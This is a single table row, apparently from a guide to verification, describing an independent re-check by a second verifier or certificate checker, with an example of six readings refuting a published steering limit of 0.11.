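| Independent re-check | A second verifier or a certificate checker agrees, and a fresh search finds no counterexample. For a short program, a hand calculation may be enough: six readings refute the published steering limit of 0.11. |
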